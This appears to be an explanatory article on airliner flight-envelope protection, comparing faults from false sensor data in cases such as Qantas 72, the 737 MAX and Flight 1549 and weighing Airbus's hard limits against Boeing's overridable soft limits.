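If Airbus is right about the JetBlue flight, the sensors were correct and the wrong value arose inside ELAC 2, so better voting between sensors would not have helped. Another computer with the same inputs would have calculated the correct command. Comparing computers or channels can reveal this kind of fault, and transferring control to a working one can end it. The autopilot's quick recovery fits that pattern but does not prove it.

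The effects of a fault inside a control computer can also be harder to limit. The A330's design capped the elevator movement that each protection could order. Corrupted data in a computer that drives the elevators might bypass such a cap, depending on where the corruption occurs. EASA's worst case for the L104 software was an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. The JetBlue flight was far from this worst case and lost only 100 ft.

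Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 falls between these types. The accelerometer was physically broken, which is a sensor fault, but software in the ADIRU selected its output. In both that event and Flight 72, the flight computers received false data from a unit that appeared to be healthy.

### Size, duration and repetition

Flight 72 had the largest and fastest command in this group, but it lasted only 1.8 seconds, at 37,000 ft, and nobody died. MCAS moved the stabilizer about fifty times more slowly than the A330's elevators moved, but it kept repeating its command until the crew cut its power, on aircraft only a few thousand feet above the ground. A false command's duration and whether it recurred seem to have mattered more to survival than its strength. Strength mattered more for injuries in the cabin, where the sudden jolts on Flight 72 and the JetBlue flight hurt people even though both aircraft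 were quickly back under control.

Pilots on the Lufthansa and Malaysia Airlines flights were high enough to try different switches and autopilots. On the first Lion Air flight with the faulty vane, a third pilot had time to watch while the other two flew. The same faults might have ended differently at 1,000 ft, so the good outcomes are only modest evidence that the crews' remedies were adequate.

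These flights are also a selected group, because investigators examine a protection when it acts wrongly or is missing, while one that prevents a stall may leave no report. The cases show how protections fail but can't be used to judge how often they do more good than harm.

| Flight | What was false | How it got past the checks | What the automatic function did | Did it repeat? | How the crew could stop it | Outcome |
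|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (A330, 2008) | AOA spikes from one of three ADIRUs | The FCPC took one unchecked value after 1.2 seconds | Ordered about 10° of nose-down elevator and shut out the sidestick for about 2 seconds | Once, less strongly | Switch off ADR 1, but no message told them to | At least 119 injured |
| Malaysia Airlines 124 (777, 2005) | Acceleration | Software readmitted an accelerometer that had failed in 2001 | Pitched the nose up and added thrust | Yes | Disconnect the autopilot and fly manually | Safe return, no injuries |
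| Lufthansa 1829 (A321, 2014) | Two of three AOA readings, stuck at 4.2° and 4.6° | The two agreed and outvoted the correct one | Ordered the nose down continuously | One lasting activation | Switch off two ADRs, losing the protection | 4,000 ft lost, safe landing |
| Lion Air 610 (737 MAX, 2018) | One AOA reading, about 21° too high | MCAS did not compare it with the other vane | Moved the stabiliser up to 2.5° at a time | More than 20 times | Cut off the electric trim, then trim by hand | 189 dead |
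| Ethiopian 302 (737 MAX, 2019) | One AOA reading, at 74.5° | MCAS did not compare it with the other vane | Moved the stabiliser up to 2.5° at a time | Several times | As above, but high speed made the wheel very hard to turn | 157 dead |
| Air France 447 (A330, 2009) | Airspeed, for about a minute | It did not: the computers detected it | Withdrew high AOA protection | Not applicable | Hold pitch and power, then lower the nose once stalled | 228 dead |
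| JetBlue 1230 (A320, 2025) | Possibly data inside ELAC 2 | Not established | Pitched the nose down for 4 to 5 seconds | No | The autopilot corrected it | 22 minor injuries |

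## Whether pilots should be able to override a protection

Airbus and Boeing both build flight-envelope protection into their fly-by-wire airliners, but they differ on whether pilots can override it. In normal law, an Airbus pilot cannot pull past the angle-of-attack limit, however far back the sidestick goes. The pilot of a Boeing 777 or 787 can exceed the limits by using extra force on the control column. On Flight 72, the captain pulled back promptly and got no response. That seems to favor Boeing's approach, though how much a working override would have helped depends on fractions of a second.

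### Hard limits and soft limits

Pilots and engineers call Airbus's limits hard and Boeing's soft. Airbus presents envelope protection as the third of three barriers against loss of control. It is meant for crews who lose track of the situation and move the controls wrongly, or who have to manoeuvre suddenly to avoid something.

As a 777 approaches a limit, the column becomes harder to move and the pilot gets visual and aural warnings. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall or overstress the aircraft. Airways Magazine sums up this approach as "command, don't constrain". Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, compared the 777 and Airbus designs for a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. He notes that 777 pilots also have a guarded overhead switch that shuts off the primary flight computers, so that the controls act directly on the surfaces.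 Airbus pilots have no similarly quick way to reach direct law.

The choice of hand controller may explain part of the difference. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan, which suggested that a gradual increase in force does not work well on a controller that moves only a short distance. Airbus may therefore have had few alternatives once it adopted the sidestick. Unpublished research is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible because a startled pilot could push a small stick through a soft limit without noticing.

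The aviation industry has not settled on one approach. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes a safety measure that calls for angle-of-attack or low-speed protection in new designs, with either hard or soft limits. The Aerospace Industries Association passed the measure on to Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier. Accident rates do not show which kind of limit is safer. Airbus (2023) states that loss-of-control accidents are 89 per cent lower on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but its examples include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Newer aircraft also differ in other ways, so the protections may not account for the whole reduction.

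### Pulling up to avoid terrain

Hard limits are most useful to a pilot who suddenly has to climb away from the ground. The Airbus procedure after a terrain warning is to pull the sidestick fully back and apply full thrust. The computers then hold the best AOA or the highest permitted load, and any extended speed brakes retract automatically.

A pilot pulling up in a conventional airliner has to limit the nose-up rate to about 3° per second to avoid a stall or excessive load, then keep the aircraft on the edge of the stall warning as its speed changes. This is hard to do well. Rogers cites the report on American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. With perfect control of the angle of attack, the aircraft could have been 300 ft above the point of first impact and climbing.

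Rogers's committee tested the escape manoeuvre in an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle. When the pilots made a set input without correcting it, neither aircraft had a distinct advantage. When they adjusted their inputs to reach a target, they got there faster and more consistently in the A330. They still preferred soft limits, because a pilot might need performance that the designers had not thought necessary. Rogers acknowledges that this preference was subjective. The measured result is more persuasive, particularly because it went against the union's position.

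Supporters of soft limits reply that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to risk damaging the aircraft. The Airbus limit is 2.5 g, but according to Aviation Today (1999), a pilot with soft limits could pull 5 g if that seemed necessary to avoid a catastrophe. The article cites Rogers as saying that a load above 3.8 g may compromise the structure, but that hitting terrain would do more damage.

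That extra load is available only at high speed. At a given AOA, lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, so the highest load factor the wing can produce is roughly:

n = (V / Vs)²

Here V is the airspeed and Vs is the stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft must fly at 1.58 times its stalling speed or faster to reach 2.5 g, and at 1.95 times or faster to reach 3.8 g. Below 1.58 times the stalling speed, the wing stalls before the aircraft reaches the 2.5 g load limit, and pulling harder then reduces lift.

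Overriding a load limit can give a fast aircraft much more performance, but overriding a correct AOA limit gives only the small margin that the designers left below the stall. The main reason to let a pilot override high AOA protection is that the AOA value may be false.

### When the designers' assumptions were wrong

A protection can also hinder a crew when its sensors are working. Rogers describes an A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 and aquaplaned on the wet runway. Its computers locked out reverse thrust and the other systems for slowing down until both main wheels carried enough weight to show that the aircraft was on the ground. By then, too little runway remained.

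On older aircraft, pilots could override this kind of lockout. Airbus instead changed the logic so that the speed brakes extend slightly when one wheel carries weight, which helps the aircraft settle. Rogers argues that preventing a pilot from overriding a system assumes its designers have considered every contingency.

Pilots of the F-16 fighter encountered a deep stall that its designers had not predicted. The flight control limits left them too little control to recover, so their last option was to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

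Boeing's director of flight test also told Rogers about lightning strikes on aircraft designed with soft limits. The strikes had welded both AOA vanes in place and caused false stall warnings. Nine years before Flight 72, Rogers warned that a pilot who could not override a protection responding to such a fault might lose control, or be unable to slow down enough to land.

Airlines sometimes choose a lower thrust limit to save fuel and engine life, and Rogers wanted pilots to be able to exceed it in an emergency. In one of his committee's 777 simulator scenarios, with a sudden change of wind during take-off, the aircraft lost an average of 380 ft with 74,000 lb of thrust per engine and 200 ft with 90,000 lb. This is a good argument against limits that exist for economic reasons, but it applies less to a limit that prevents a stall, since exceeding that one doesn't give the pilot extra lift.

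### Protections acting on correct data

The best-known case of a hard limit acting on correct data and affecting a pilot's control is the Hudson River ditching of 15 January 2009. US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost almost all thrust after striking birds near New York, and the captain landed on the river. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

The NTSB's findings on US Airways Flight 1549 include points for both sides. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) lists the finding that the captain improved the outcome by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, which kept the aircraft in normal law with its stall protection. But he had difficulty holding his intended speed, and the resulting high AOA made it harder to raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent (the flare).

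The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states more directly that AOA protection inhibited the flare when the captain pulled back. The AOA rose from about 8° to about 13° during the final descent, and the aircraft touched down at about 125 knots. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the aircraft was descending at 12.5 ft per second. The A320's ditching certification had assumed 3.5 ft per second. The impact broke open the rear fuselage.

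To reach the lower rate in the last 2 seconds, the captain would have had to reduce the descent rate by 4.5 ft per second every second. That requires an extra 0.14 g, or about 14 per cent more lift. An override would have let him attempt this, but it could have helped only if the wing could still produce that much extra lift. Otherwise, pulling harder would have stalled the aircraft and made the impact worse.

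The NTSB named several factors as contributing to the fuselage damage: the FAA's approval of the ditching certification without checking whether pilots could meet its conditions, the lack of ditching training, and the captain's difficulty with speed under an extreme workload. It did not include the protection among them. Its recommendation on the protection, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, was to teach Airbus pilots how AOA protection can change the aircraft's response, and did not call for an override.

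The ATSB's *Flight envelope protection event involving an Airbus A320, VH-VFJ* (2014) describes a less dramatic case. On 7 September 2013, a Jetstar A320 was approaching Auckland when the captain pulled the thrust levers back to idle to stop it from accelerating. This also disconnected the automatic thrust, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft slowed below its approach speed of 136 knots. At 120 knots and about 1,700 ft, the "speed speed speed" warning sounded.

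The captain pushed the levers forward, but the speed was still falling. At 116 knots, a function called alpha floor commanded full thrust. About 5 seconds later, with the speed back to 129 knots, the captain disconnected the automatic thrust and took over. He was already correcting the problem, so the protection may have added little. But it was a backup in case he reacted too slowly, and he could switch it off once the danger had passed. It is easier to design a thrust protection that pilots can override than an elevator protection they can override, because a few seconds of unwanted thrust rarely hurt anyone.

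### An immediate override on Flight 72

The ATSB puts the start of the first pitch-down at 0442:27, the captain's pull and the maximum elevator position at 0442:28, and the lowest vertical acceleration at 0442:29. These times are in whole seconds, so the captain could have pulled anywhere from a moment to almost 2 seconds after the pitch-down began. The times also don't show whether he pulled before or after the elevators reached their maximum.

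The following estimates of an override's effects assume that the captain's pull would have immediately cancelled the nose-down command and returned the elevators to neutral. They also assume that the elevators moved at 15° per second in both directions and that the command would otherwise have lasted 1.8 seconds. Multiplying the elevator angle by the time it lasted gives a rough measure of the push on the nose, and the estimates treat the loss of vertical acceleration as proportional to that measure.

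| Captain's reaction time | Largest nose-down elevator angle | Elevators back at neutral after | Push on the nose, compared with no override | Lowest acceleration near the centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5° | 1.0 s | 21% | +0.6 g |
| 1.0 s | 10° | 1.7 s | 56% | 0 g |
| 1.5 s | 10° | 2.2 s | 83% | −0.5 g |
| No override | 10° | 2.5 s | 100% | −0.8 g |

If the pilots had been able to override the protection and had reacted within half a second, almost everyone would have stayed on the floor or in their seats. If they had taken 1 second, people near the middle of the aircraft would have floated briefly, while those at the back, where the forces were stronger, would still have risen towards the ceiling. If they had taken 1.5 seconds, the override would have softened the impacts but probably not prevented many of them.

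The calculation leaves out the nose-up elevator the captain would have added, which would have increased the benefit of an override. It also leaves out the delay between an elevator movement and the aircraft's response, which would have reduced the benefit. An override could therefore have prevented a substantial share of the injuries, but the recorded times are consistent with anything from most of them to only a few.

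Boeing's kind of override might also have worked differently from the one in this calculation. The ATSB described the captain's pull as moderate, but exceeding a soft limit takes deliberate extra force, so he might have needed another moment to realise that he should pull harder. But a soft limit mainly warns the pilot and makes the column heavier, so false AOA data might never have caused an abrupt 10° elevator movement. Preventing the movement would have helped the passengers more than letting the captain cancel it after it had started.

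An override would have had more time to work in the second pitch-down than in the first. The captain pulled back at 0445:09, and the elevators did not reach their maximum until 0445:11. But the second pitch-down was milder, so there was less harm to prevent.

### Faults that last or return

Pilots have a better chance of responding in time when a fault continues. The two pitch-downs on Flight 72 were 2 minutes and 41 seconds apart. In December 2008, another Qantas crew, using a procedure for the same fault, switched off the faulty unit's air data in 28 seconds. If the captain of Flight 72 had known of a way to disconnect the protection, he could easily have used it in time to prevent the second pitch-down, but not the first.

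When a fault can trigger a protection repeatedly, pilots need a way to turn the protection off for the rest of the flight, as the repeated MCAS commands on the 737 MAX showed. A temporary override keeps the aircraft flying only as long as someone keeps using it correctly, and it takes up attention that the crew need to find the fault.

### The cost of a mistaken override

An override would also be available in a real approach to a stall, when a startled pilot may pull back. Whether it makes flying safer depends on a comparison of two quantities:

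false activations × harm prevented > genuine activations × chance of a mistaken override × harm caused

Suppose that a genuine activation prevents a stall once in every million flight hours. At that hypothetical rate, there would be 28 genuine activations for each false one, because the A330 and A340 record shows one pitch-down like Flight 72's in 28 million flight hours. If an override prevented all the harm from the false activation, and overriding a genuine one did equal harm, pilots could misuse the override in no more than 1 in 28 genuine cases before it did more harm than it prevented. If a stall did ten times as much harm as a false activation, the limit would be 1 in 280.

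Nobody knows the true figures, but the harms are clearly unequal. No one died on Flight 72, while everyone on Air France 447 died after a pilot stalled an A330 that had lost its stall protection and the crew did not respond to the stall warning. Air France 447 is an imperfect comparison for a soft limit, because the pilots' sidesticks did not become heavier as the stall approached. Still, the accident makes it hard to assume that pilots would misuse an override very rarely.

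Pilots have a stronger need to override a protection when false activations are more common or more dangerous. Both were true of MCAS, so 737 MAX pilots had a much stronger need for a way to stop it. How much authority pilots should have over a protection therefore depends partly on how well its designers have guarded it against false data.

### Alternatives to a simple override

Unlike an override, a limit on a protection's authority works before the pilot reacts. The two pitch-downs allow a rough estimate of its effect. In the first, 10.3° of elevator came with a drop of 1.8 g from normal, and in the second, 5.4° came with a drop of 0.8 g. That is about 0.15 to 0.17 g per degree, so a 4° limit would have kept the lowest acceleration at about +0.3 to +0.4 g. People would have felt much lighter but would not have hit the ceiling. By this estimate, such a limit would have protected the passengers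 better than an override used after 1 second.

A lower limit on the elevator command doesn't let a pilot remove the protection by mistake, but it weakens the protection in every genuine emergency. For example, 4° of nose-down elevator might not stop a strong pitch-up at high speed. A designer could start with 4° and allow the rest only if the high AOA continued, but this would give a pilot who was pulling back in error slightly longer to make the stall worse.

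Another option is for the computers to turn off a protection when their data sources disagree. On Flight 72, the first large AOA spike came almost two minutes before the first pitch-down. If the computers had switched to alternate law at that spike, high AOA protection could not have acted, and the elevators would have moved no more than about 6°. But under this design, a brief disturbance in one sensor would remove stall protection from a healthy aircraft, possibly in turbulence that had also startled the crew. A mistaken pull on the sidestick could then cause a stall.

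Airbus has mostly moved in the opposite direction, towards keeping automatic functions available. It states that normal-law protections remain after any single system failure, although some combinations of failures can remove them. Airbus (2023) also describes an A350 autopilot that can stay engaged after sensor failures that would have disconnected earlier autopilots. Airbus has been adding this capability to the A320 and A330 since 2020. This leaves pilots with less to do in an emergency, but the computers have to be better at excluding false data. On Flight 72, the protections remained available after a single ADIRU failed, which allowed them to push the nose down.

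A dedicated disconnect lets the pilot decide whether to override a protection. Some smaller airliners have a disconnect for the stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward when the aircraft nears a stall. Rogers describes a button on the control yoke of the Embraer EMB-145 that disengages the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together. The Canadair CRJ has a disconnect switch near the captain's knee. On some earlier aircraft, pilots could not turn off a faulty pusher and had to hold the column back against it.

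An override control that is easier to reach is also easier to use by mistake. A pilot can press a button on the yoke almost as quickly as they can pull back on it, but may also press it in fright during a real stall. The 777's guarded overhead switch is much harder to use by mistake, but no pilot could have reached a switch like that during the 1.8 seconds of Flight 72's first nose-down command. A button that disabled the protection only while the pilot held it down would limit the harm from a mistake, but would be less suitable for a fault that lasted several minutes.

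The retrofit rules for the 737 MAX require a milder disconnect that only silences false stall and overspeed warnings. Using it by mistake would not move the controls or remove a limit, but the crew could lose an important warning of a real stall.

Pilots can also disable a protection indirectly by switching off its data sources. Switching off one ADR would have been enough on Flight 72. Switching off two, as the Lufthansa A321 crew did, forces alternate law, which removes stall protection even if it was working correctly. It also leaves only one source of air data for the main displays. If one of the three ADRs is faulty and the pilots choose at random, they will keep the faulty one a third of the time. On an A330 at cruising speed, it could then still cause a false nose-down command, because anti pitch-up compensation remains active in alternate law.
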